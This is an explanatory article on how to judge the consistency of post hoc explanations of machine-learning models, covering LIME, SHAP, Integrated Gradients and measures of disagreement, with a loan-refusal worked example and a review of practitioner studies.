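# Deciding when an explanation of an AI model is consistent enough to accept

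## What does it mean for an explanation to be consistent?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to establish why a model produced a particular output. Many models in finance, medicine and public policy, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs through many adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a trained model and one of its predictions and return an account of what drove the prediction. They call these accounts post hoc because they come after training and from outside the model.

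Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, and some give a different explanation each time they run. Anyone who wants to act on an explanation, for example to answer a complaint or check a model for bias, has to decide how much of this variation to tolerate. One way is to set an acceptance threshold, a score that an explanation must reach on a stated measure before anyone uses it. But consistency covers several separate properties, and an explanation can score well on one and poorly on another.

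Suppose a bank runs a model on seven facts about each loan applicant, which machine-learning researchers call features: outstanding debt, credit history, income, savings, length of employment, age and postcode. The model estimates one applicant's risk of default at 0.80. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

### How the main methods work

A common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. A positive number here means that the feature raised the estimated risk, and a negative number means that the feature lowered it.

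Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the best-known attribution methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. The procedure generates a few thousand imaginary applicants by adding random noise to the real applicant's figures, runs the model on every one of them, and gives more weight to those who stay close to the real applicant. It then fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, choosing the function *g* that minimises

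$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the real applicant, *z* runs over the imaginary ones, and the weight π shrinks with distance from *x*. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A large coefficient on debt means that, among people much like this applicant, small differences in debt went with large differences in estimated risk. The user can change the weighting function, and the explanation changes with it, as Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) point out in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. The imaginary applicants are also a random draw, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's output.

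Lundberg and Lee proposed a different method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the calculation as going through every order in which the features could become known, noting how much the output changes when a given feature joins those already known, and averaging those changes.

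Suppose for a moment that only debt and credit history matter. With neither known, the model's output is 0.20. With debt alone it is 0.50, with history alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. Debt adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its share is 0.35. History adds 0.20 or 0.30, so its share is 0.25. The two shares sum to 0.60, which is exactly the gap between 0.20 and 0.80. For a full set of features *F* the same calculation reads

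$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

where *f(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are known.

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so SHAP fills the gap with background values that somebody has to choose, such as the average over the bank's data. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three reasonable-looking axioms. Their theorem holds only once the rule for missing features is fixed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that it leaves the choice of rule open. Two analysts can therefore both run SHAP correctly on the refused applicant and get different numbers, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that SHAP has one right answer.

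Gradient methods apply to models, such as neural networks, whose output has a derivative with respect to each input. The simplest version reports that derivative: how fast the estimated risk rises as debt rises by a tiny amount. But a derivative describes a single point. If the risk estimate has already levelled off at this applicant's level of debt, the derivative is close to zero even though the debt sank the application. Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) through a method named Integrated Gradients. The user picks a reference input *x′* that stands for "feature absent" (a black image for a picture classifier, perhaps an applicant with no debt and otherwise average figures for the loan), and the method adds up the derivatives along the straight line from the reference input to the real one:

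$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Because the formula includes the reference input *x′*, changing *x′* will generally change the attributions.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, without using attributions. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with 4,000 euros less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A search procedure finds an input that is close to the real one, differs from it in few features and receives the other decision. Several different counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, since higher savings might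 have worked as well as lower debt. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, treats diversity among counterfactuals as a merit because it gives people alternatives.

Differing attributions can also both be true. Amparore and colleagues trace much of the difference between LIME and SHAP to two meanings of "important". In LIME, a feature is important if small changes around the applicant's actual value change the output. In SHAP, it is important if replacing the background value with the applicant's value changes the output. Suppose an applicant has an enormous debt. A few hundred euros more or less would not change the prediction, so LIME gives debt a small coefficient. But going from the average debt to this applicant's debt changes the prediction a great deal, so SHAP gives debt a large share.

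### Four kinds of consistency

In the broadest sense, explanations are consistent if they stay the same when something changes that should not matter. The change can be in the run, the input, the method or the model, and each gives a property that can be tested separately.

Rerun stability is how similar a method's explanations are when it runs repeatedly on the same model and input. Amparore and colleagues call it "reiteration similarity". To measure it, they run a method many times on one case, record the set of features each run selects, and average the overlap between pairs of runs. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. LIME can fail this test because every run draws a new sample of imaginary applicants. SHAP's stability depends on the number of features. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, or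 2⁷ = 128 subsets in the loan example. The general-purpose SHAP software uses every subset by default for up to eleven features. With more features, it samples subsets, so repeated runs can differ.

Input stability is about how similar the explanations are for nearly identical inputs that receive the same prediction. If one applicant owes 9,000 euros and another 9,050, and the model gives both a risk of 0.80, most people would expect near-identical explanations. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) includes several measures, one of which divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs and takes the largest ratio. A high ratio doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) observes that where the model's output changes steeply, an explanation that reflects the model will also change steeply,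 which looks like instability. Counterfactual explanations are local by design, so it is hard to know how stable they should be, and *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) leaves that question open.

Cross-method agreement means that different methods give the same explanation for one prediction of one model. Schuster and Boge (2025), two philosophers of science, define it formally in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. One translates the second method's output into the form of the first, and the distance between the two must fall below a tolerance ε. The comparison requires both methods to have the same explanatory goal, so that an explanation of one refusal is not compared with an explanation of the whole model. Schuster and Boge give no value for ε and leave it to the context.

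Cross-model agreement measures how similar one method's explanations are for different models. Many problems have a set of models, known as the Rashomon set, that predict about equally well on the same data. The bank might have had two models with the same error rate, one that relies more on debt and one that relies more on income. SHAP would return different explanations for them, each correct about its own model. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues do not require cross-model agreement, and their reasoning seems sound. Low agreement shows that the explanation depends on which model the bank chose. This still matters to the applicant, who would have received a different reason from an equally accurate model. It is reasonable to hold every method to a much weaker requirement, that two networks computing exactly the same function receive the same attributions. *A Survey of Safety and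 Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists this property, implementation invariance, among the axioms behind Integrated Gradients.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Amparore and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict from ten features whether a person often consumes caffeine. They explained one prediction fifty times with LIME and fifty times with SHAP, keeping the four most important features each time. SHAP had perfect rerun stability, returning the same explanation every time. LIME's four features varied between runs and differed from SHAP's. A threshold on rerun stability would have accepted the SHAP explanation, but a strict threshold on cross-method agreement would have rejected it.

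### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, and none of the four kinds of consistency measures it. Dembinsky and colleagues call it fidelity and divide it into correctness, meaning that the explanation contains only what drove the prediction, and completeness, meaning that it contains everything that did. They call fidelity the foundation of the whole evaluation because an explanation without it can be completely arbitrary.

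Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what people expect to see. Suppose the loan model relies mostly on postcode. A loan officer would probably be convinced by an explanation that ranks debt first, although it is unfaithful, while a faithful explanation that ranks postcode first would look wrong. The officer could not tell from the second explanation alone whether the fault was in the explanation or in the model, since either could make it look strange.

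An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. A procedure that returns "debt first, history second" for every applicant, without running the model, has perfect rerun stability and input stability. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* makes this objection to a widely used stability measure. Schuster and Boge address it by requiring, in each of their criteria, that explanations be similar for similar cases and different for clearly different ones. The constant procedure fails the second requirement, but a subtler error that varies regularly from applicant to applicant could satisfy both.

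Faithfulness also has measurement problems. In the caffeine example, Amparore and colleagues checked how well each explanation, read as a linear formula, matched the model's classifications in the neighbourhood of the case. LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375. They also checked how closely the four leading features reproduced the model's output for the case itself, and SHAP scored 0.949 against LIME's 0.78. As they acknowledge, the neighbourhood test favours LIME almost by construction, because LIME fits its formula to such a neighbourhood. The measure of faithfulness therefore has to be specified before it can be used to choose between two explanations.

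### One word for several properties

The literature uses "consistency" and "stability" in conflicting senses, so a threshold from one publication may not apply to the property the reader has in mind. In *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), consistency means similarity across models and stability means similarity across similar inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" only for similarity across repeated runs and call input stability "continuity". Mitra and Gilpin (2023) note in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications* that no standard definition exists. Their own definition requires repeated runs to give the same result and different methods to give similar ones. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* found input stability called "continuity", "sensitivity" and "consistency" in three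 publications. Alongside the more familiar sense of "stability", *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) records its use for the similarity of feature rankings across cross-validation folds, where each model is trained on a different portion of the data.

The claim that SHAP is consistent can be misleading, because "consistency" is also the name of one of Lundberg and Lee's three axioms. Under this axiom, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's attribution should not fall. Shapley values provably satisfy the axiom, but the sampled approximations that the software returns for larger problems can still change from run to run.

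*Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) starts from what people expect of each other. Someone who explains a choice by saying that they like small cars should not ask for a huge one the next week without giving a reason. Consistency in this sense is between an explanation and later decisions. If the bank tells one applicant that it refused the loan because their debt was above half of their income, and then lends to a similar applicant with a higher ratio, the first explanation looks false. There may be a good reason for the conflict, because most explanations hold only for cases similar to the one they explain, but the applicants do not know how similar a case must be.

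### Six measures and a worked example

Setting a threshold for consistency requires a numerical measure of how much two attributions differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement, then defined six measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. These measures compare the attributions' rankings and signs instead of subtracting their values, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of the output are on different scales.

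Four of the measures concern the top *k* features, meaning the *k* features whose attributions are largest in size regardless of sign. Write *T(A)* and *T(B)* for the top-*k* sets of explanations *A* and *B*. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* that the two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T(A)\cap T(B)|}{k}$$

The other three keep the denominator *k* and count fewer features in the numerator:

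- Rank agreement counts the features that appear in both sets and hold the same position in both rankings.
- Sign agreement counts the features that appear in both sets and have the same sign in both explanations.
- Signed-rank agreement counts the features that appear in both sets with the same position and the same sign.

It follows that rank agreement and sign agreement can never exceed feature agreement, and that signed-rank agreement can never exceed either of them.

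The two remaining measures work on a set of *n* features that the user selects, which may be all of them. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each feature. Without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement takes every pair of features and asks whether both explanations put the same member of the pair higher:

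$$\text{pairwise rank agreement}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in the same order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose two methods explain the refused loan. Method A ranks the features debt, history, income, savings, employment, age, postcode. Method B ranks them history, debt, savings, income, employment, age, postcode. Every feature has the same sign in both explanations, and the rankings differ only in the order of debt and history and the order of income and savings.

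At *k* = 3 the top set is debt, history and income for A, and history, debt and savings for B. They share two features out of three, which gives a feature agreement of 0.67. Neither shared feature holds the same position in both rankings, so rank agreement is 0. Over all seven features, four ranks differ by one place each, the sum of squared differences is 4, and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/336 = 0.93. Of the 21 pairs, 19 stand in the same order. Suppose that the bank has set its acceptance threshold at 0.8:

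| Measure | Features compared | Score | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top 3 | 0.67 | fails |
| Rank agreement | top 3 | 0 | fails |
| Sign agreement | top 3 | 0.67 | fails |
| Signed-rank agreement | top 3 | 0 | fails |
| Spearman's correlation | all 7 | 0.93 | passes |
| Pairwise rank agreement | all 7 | 0.90 | passes |

Whether the same two explanations pass depends on the measure. The high scores come largely from employment, age and postcode, which both methods rank last and in the same order. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of features include at least one of these three, and the methods agree on all fifteen. If the user compares only the top four features, Spearman's correlation drops to 0.60 and pairwise rank agreement to 4/6, or 0.67, and both scores now fail.

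The choice of *k* has just as large an effect. Feature agreement is 0 at *k* = 1, because A puts debt first and B puts history first. It is 1 at *k* = 2, 0.67 at *k* = 3, and 1 again from *k* = 4 onwards. Rank agreement stays at 0 up to *k* = 4 and reaches only 3/7, or 0.43, at *k* = 7. Another common measure of overlap, which Amparore and colleagues apply to repeated runs, divides the number of shared features by the number in either set instead of by *k*. It gives 0.50 at *k* = 3, where feature agreement is 0.67. None of these figures is corrected for chance, although two random rankings of seven features would share 43% of their top three on average.

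Mitra and Gilpin object to Spearman's measure for a related reason. Swapping the first two features lowers the score as much as swapping the last two, although people who read explanations care far more about the top of the list. Their alternative, the Shreyan Distance (a similarity score, despite its name), gives each position a weight that falls steadily from first to last. With five features, swapping the last two yields 0.925 and swapping the first two yields 0.775. For the loan, their formula gives 0.79, just under the threshold that Spearman's correlation easily exceeds. However, the weights are a judgement about readers, which Mitra and Gilpin support with argument rather than a study.

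Signs can matter more than any of this. Suppose method B had given debt a negative number, as if the debt had lowered the estimated risk. The applicant would then receive one explanation in which the debt led to the refusal and another in which it helped the application. With features ranked by size, ignoring sign, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.93 and feature agreement still 0.67. Only the two measures that include signs could reflect the contradiction, and sign agreement at *k* = 3 would fall to 0.33.

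The right measure for the bank depends on what it will do with the explanation. An analyst who wants a general picture of how the model treats applicants may be content with agreement over all seven features. If the refusal letter gives a single main reason, the relevant comparison is *k* = 1, where agreement is 0 because the letter would name debt under method A and credit history under method B.

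## What do practitioners do when explanations disagree?

When explanations disagree, someone at the bank has to choose which reason goes in the refusal letter. The most detailed evidence on how people make such choices comes from a study by Krishna and colleagues, first released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. They interviewed data scientists about disagreement, measured how much six explanation methods disagree, and then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a second group that partly overlapped with the first.

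### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked for three American companies in technology and financial services, and all of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Both figures are probably higher than they would be across the profession, because the researchers recruited through the companies' explainable-machine-learning groups and mailing lists. Members of these are more likely than most practitioners to try a second method, and so to see a disagreement.

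Twenty-one interviewees called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically read the first five to ten. Nineteen paid close attention to the sign of a feature's contribution, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost all of the interviewees (24) thought that the contribution values could not be compared across methods.

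One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same model's prediction that a loan should be denied. In the first, a bankruptcy contributed to the denial, and in the second, it counted against the denial. The interviewee would trust the prediction under the first explanation but not under the second.

### How far the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the general-purpose version of SHAP) and four gradient methods: Vanilla Gradient (the plain derivative), SmoothGrad (which averages derivatives at points around the input), Gradient × Input (which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value) and Integrated Gradients. For the methods that use sampling, they took enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so random variation between runs accounts for little of the disagreement.

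Their main test used COMPAS, a dataset with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. It is named after a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained a neural network to predict whether the tool would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, which means the two methods' rankings of the facts were closer to opposite than to identical.

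Vanilla Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. Only the second pair takes into account how large a feature's value is, or how far it lies from the reference input. As with LIME and SHAP, some of the disagreement therefore comes from different meanings of "important".

The researchers called disagreement non-trivial when the rank correlation fell below 0.50 or any other measure fell below 0.75. The 0.75 cut-off is lenient for feature agreement on COMPAS, where the comparison covered the top five of seven features. Two random rankings of seven features would share 71% of their top five on average, so a feature agreement just above 0.75 is hardly better than chance.

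Explanation methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features each, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more room for rankings to differ. Their follow-up only partly supports this. Disagreement did not change drastically across datasets with up to 128 features, but on the largest dataset LIME and KernelSHAP had a much lower rank correlation with the other methods. The type of model may matter too. On both COMPAS and German Credit, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features.

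For text, the researchers used a network that sorts news articles by topic, with each word as a feature. They compared the eleven words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings would score about 0.02, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but too little to be of much use to a reader.

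On images, one pair of methods agreed closely and another hardly at all. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement depends on the size of the units scored. But the two pairs differed in their methods as well as their units, so either could explain the result.

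Weighted rank agreement, a more lenient measure, also shows somewhat less disagreement. It gives partial credit when both methods place a feature in the top *k* but at different positions. For the refused loan at *k* = 3, it is 0.44, while ordinary rank agreement is 0.

These results come from models that are small and old by 2026 standards, so the numbers should not be applied to large language models. They are still the standard reference, however. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that explainability research should settle its definitions and tests before it produces more methods, cites them as the evidence that methods contradict one another.

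### Which explanation people rely on

In the second study, 25 people compared explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked in industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations and was told to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. The researchers say they chose cases with strong disagreement, but their appendix describes choosing those with the highest rank correlation, so it is unclear how typical the pairs were. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

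Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, and in 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Some wanted to know more about the case, some trusted neither explanation, and others would have asked an expert or combined the two explanations. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, but Gradient × Input in only 7.0%.

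Krishna and colleagues sorted the stated reasons into three main groups. In 33% of cases the participant thought one method better because of its theory or because it was more recent. In 32% one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and in 23% the participant said that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data. The most common reason varied with the method:

| Method chosen | Most common reason | Share of reasons for that method |
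|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | It suits tabular data | 36% |
| LIME | It suits tabular data | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | Something in the explanation shown, such as signs that fit intuition | 58% |
| Integrated Gradients | The paper behind it is better | 86% |

Reasons of theory, recency and habit make up 56% of the total, and they would mostly have applied whatever the two explanations contained. For example, a participant who prefers SHAP for tabular data would prefer it for every defendant. This is a weak reason to believe a particular explanation, but a person who always uses the same method has chosen it before seeing the results, and so cannot pick the more convenient explanation in each case.

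People who choose by intuition do consider the explanation itself, but they judge whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on race, anyone who preferred the more intuitive explanation would have discarded the one that revealed the problem. Academic participants cited intuition more often than those from industry (40% against 26%), while industry participants more often cited theory (42% against 25%). With a dozen or so people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

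The study had no correct answers to compare the participants' choices with, so it cannot show that they chose badly. SHAP may well have been the better choice in many of the pairs, but few participants gave a reason that would help establish that it was.

SHAP's popularity extends beyond data scientists. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators saw explanations of predictions about which students were likely to pass a course. For one course, 80% of the educators trusted the SHAP explanation most.

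### Where the figure of 86% comes from

Krishna and colleagues' most quoted result is that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements by personal rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve them. In their introduction, they describe this figure as a share of the participants in their second study, but it is based on far fewer people.

Twenty of the 25 participants had used explanation methods in their work, but one of them declined to answer because they were not a practitioner. Fourteen of the other 19 said they encountered disagreement in their daily work, and three of the remaining five had never paid much attention to it. The figure is based only on the answers of those 14. Seven of them described personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no method for resolving disagreements, and several hoped researchers would provide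 one. Of the last two, one would use a measure of fidelity and the other said they might try to.

The 86% is therefore 12 people out of 14. The 14 respondents were not a random sample of practitioners, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 98%. It is fair to conclude that most of them had no principled procedure, but the exact percentage is too unreliable to use in an argument about the profession as a whole.

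### Later surveys and interviews

Later evidence is similar, although it rarely concerns disagreement itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project, about 71% of them in academia. When asked why they had chosen their method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% said rigorous research backed it. Respondents could give several answers. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 techniques in total.

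The same respondents described how they had checked whether their explanations were correct:

- 44% compared them with expert knowledge.
- 38% ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- 35% used a quantitative measure.
- 12% ran a user study.
- 24% did not check at all, and most of these assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

The most common check was comparison with expert knowledge. This is open to the same objection as intuition, since experts know the subject but not necessarily the model. About 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 76% found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which some data scientists were enthusiastic about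 explanations they misunderstood. *Why do explanations fail?* reports that the same study found that practitioners often overlook faithfulness and may select an explanation because the method is popular.

Researchers have done little to make the choice easier. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It marked 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, which 71% of the surveyed users relied on. The classifications are approximate, since the language model matched the researchers' answers 88% of the time in a check of 25 items.

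Interviews in industry suggest that companies have not filled the gap with their own rules. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. The interviewees disagreed about what future AI standards should require, but they agreed that existing standards, both inside and outside companies, were nearly absent, poor or too lax. Some thought that certifiers would only need to test a system's performance, while others expected certifiers to require developers to understand their models in depth. Decker and colleagues also found that safety engineers, who might be expected to set a minimum standard for explanations, were largely unfamiliar with explanation methods.

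For the more recent *ExCritique* (2026), researchers interviewed nine people who evaluate explanations that AI systems write in prose. The five from industry said they almost always let automated judges score generated text, because they need results quickly and can seldom afford human annotators. Another participant, a professor, collects human ratings for a small part of the data and compares them with the automated scores. The participants found automated evaluation useful but worried about what a score meant and whether it reflected the quality of the explanation. A minimum score would be easy to add to such a system but hard to justify while its users cannot interpret the scores.

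### Whether anyone uses a written threshold

No study appears to have found a practitioner who accepts or rejects explanations using a written threshold set in advance. The closest cases are the two respondents in Krishna and colleagues' study who mentioned fidelity and the 35% of respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study who used a quantitative measure. Using a measure doesn't imply using a threshold, because a person can calculate a score and accept the explanation regardless of the result.

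These studies may have found no written standard partly because of the questions they asked. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how people had evaluated correctness, not whether an explanation had to reach a certain score or what happened if it fell short. A written standard seems most likely where explanations are used to comply with regulations, and only 9% of their respondents used them for that. The studies could easily have missed a bank with an internal rule for its refusal letters. The only numerical cut-offs in the studies are 0.75 and 0.50, which Krishna and colleagues used to describe their own measurements. Nobody mentions either number in the interview answers they report.

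## Does agreement show that an explanation is correct?

Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed run several explanation methods on the same prediction. If debt raised the applicant's estimated risk according to both LIME and SHAP, the bank seems to have better grounds for naming debt in the refusal letter than if it had run only one of them. How much better those grounds are depends on how likely the two methods are to make the same mistake.

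### The argument from independent errors

Schuster and Boge take the argument from robustness analysis, the scientific practice of checking a result by reaching it in several ways. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who called truth "the intersection of independent lies". Every explanation method distorts the model by simplifying it, but LIME and SHAP distort it in different ways, so an error caused by one method's simplifications should not appear in the other's explanation.

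Suppose the bank wants to know whether debt raised or lowered the estimated risk. Before it runs any method, both signs are equally likely, and each method gets the sign right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. There are only two signs, so two wrong methods always agree. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

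$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}=0.84$$

If their errors are fully shared, the methods always agree and are still right only 70% of the time, so running the second method has added nothing. Partly shared errors give a result in between:

| Correlation between the errors | How often the methods agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.75 |
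| 1 (fully shared) | 100% | 0.70 |

For methods of a given accuracy, then, frequent agreement is a reason to give each agreement less weight.

Agreement can count for more when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each method names the most important of seven features, is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other six. Two independent methods that name the same feature are then right 97% of the time. But if something unusual about the model causes each method to get the sign right only 40% of the time, agreement lowers the probability that the sign is right from 40% to 31%. The bank would rarely know which situation it was in, because it has no correct explanation to check the methods against.

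### How far the methods are independent

Some methods with different names perform nearly the same calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several cases. KernelSHAP's estimates match the exact Shapley values on average. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network, approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between the reference input and the real one become small. LRP, which also works backwards, gives the same result as Gradient × Input on some simple networks. Agreement within any of these pairs confirms that the software works but gives little further evidence that the explanation is correct. The close agreement that Krishna and colleagues found between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients probably has a similar cause.

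Two explanations produced by the same method do not necessarily share the same errors either. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a neural network that finds floods in satellite radar images. Their method hides one patch of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes. They varied the size and shape of the patch and tried five ways of filling it in, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Two analysts could therefore agree because they both kept the default settings, while a third who used different settings got another answer.

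Two explanation methods may agree often because both are accurate or because they make the same errors, so their rate of agreement doesn't show how correlated their errors are. Measuring that correlation would require models whose correct explanations are known. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness if developers trained the model to produce it.

### Testing each method before comparing them

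Methods can agree perfectly without responding to the model. For example, two companies could sell the constant procedure, which returns "debt first, history second" for every applicant, under different names. Their products would always agree, but they would be useless as explanations of the model.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that could have produced the prediction. An explanation rules out a model if that model would have received a different explanation. The constant explanation does not meet this definition, because every model would have received it.

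Schuster and Boge try to exclude such cases by testing each method by itself before comparing it with others. They call their criterion for a single method explanation method robustness. Write *z* for an input together with the model's output, *X(z)* for the method's explanation, *d′* for the distance between two cases and *d* for the distance between two explanations. The criterion has two parts:

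$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)>\delta'$$

The upper condition is input stability. The lower one, which demands different explanations for clearly different cases, rules out the constant explanation.

Only methods that pass are then tested for explanatory robustness, the criterion for agreement. It requires two methods to agree on the same case, and it requires one method's explanation of a case to differ from the other method's explanation of a clearly different case. The second requirement is meant to catch methods that agree when they should not.

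Some real methods give similar explanations for very different models. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered most. For most types of map, a trained network's maps looked very similar to those of an untrained network with random weights. Since the two networks compute very different things, their explanations should have differed.

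A correct method could fail the criterion that different cases need different explanations, because two applicants may differ in income, age and postcode and still have been refused for the same reason. Schuster and Boge allow for this by requiring only that similar explanations of distant cases be rare, but somebody then has to decide how rare, as well as choose all the other tolerances.

The criteria also don't test for independence. Two programs that both calculate SHAP values would agree, so if SHAP passed the test for a single method, both programs would meet all the criteria. LIME and SHAP, however, can disagree because they use different definitions of "important". Schuster and Boge would say that neither explanation can then be trusted, which seems too strict when each may be correct under its own definition.

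Their study is also purely conceptual, as they acknowledge. They cite cases in which failing a criterion exposed a bad method, but no one has tested whether an explanation that passes both is more likely to be correct, so the criteria are more convincing as grounds for rejecting an explanation than for believing it.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Shared axioms can also make methods agree. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the reference inputs. In the paper's sense, a method is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model does. For example, if the model is a sum of separate functions of debt, income and other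 features, the attribution for debt is the same as if the function of debt were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP satisfy both axioms.

For a model of this additive kind, the two axioms leave only one possible answer:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=f_{\text{debt}}(x)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_{\text{debt}}(X)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the applicant and *X* is a random reference input. Every complete and linear method must return this number if it uses the same reference inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would therefore agree exactly, and the bank would learn nothing new from running the second method.

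The formula contains the function's value at the applicant's debt and its average over the reference inputs, but not its slope. Suppose debt contributes 0.20 to the estimated risk for the only reference input, an applicant with no debt, and 0.50 for the real applicant, who owes 10,000 euros. In one model, the contribution rises in a straight line between these two points. In another, it rises to 0.70 at 8,000 euros and then falls in a straight line, passing through 0.50 at 10,000. Debt has an attribution of 0.30 in both models. If the applicant repaid 1,000 euros, the contribution would fall to 0.47 in the first model and rise to 0.60 in the second.

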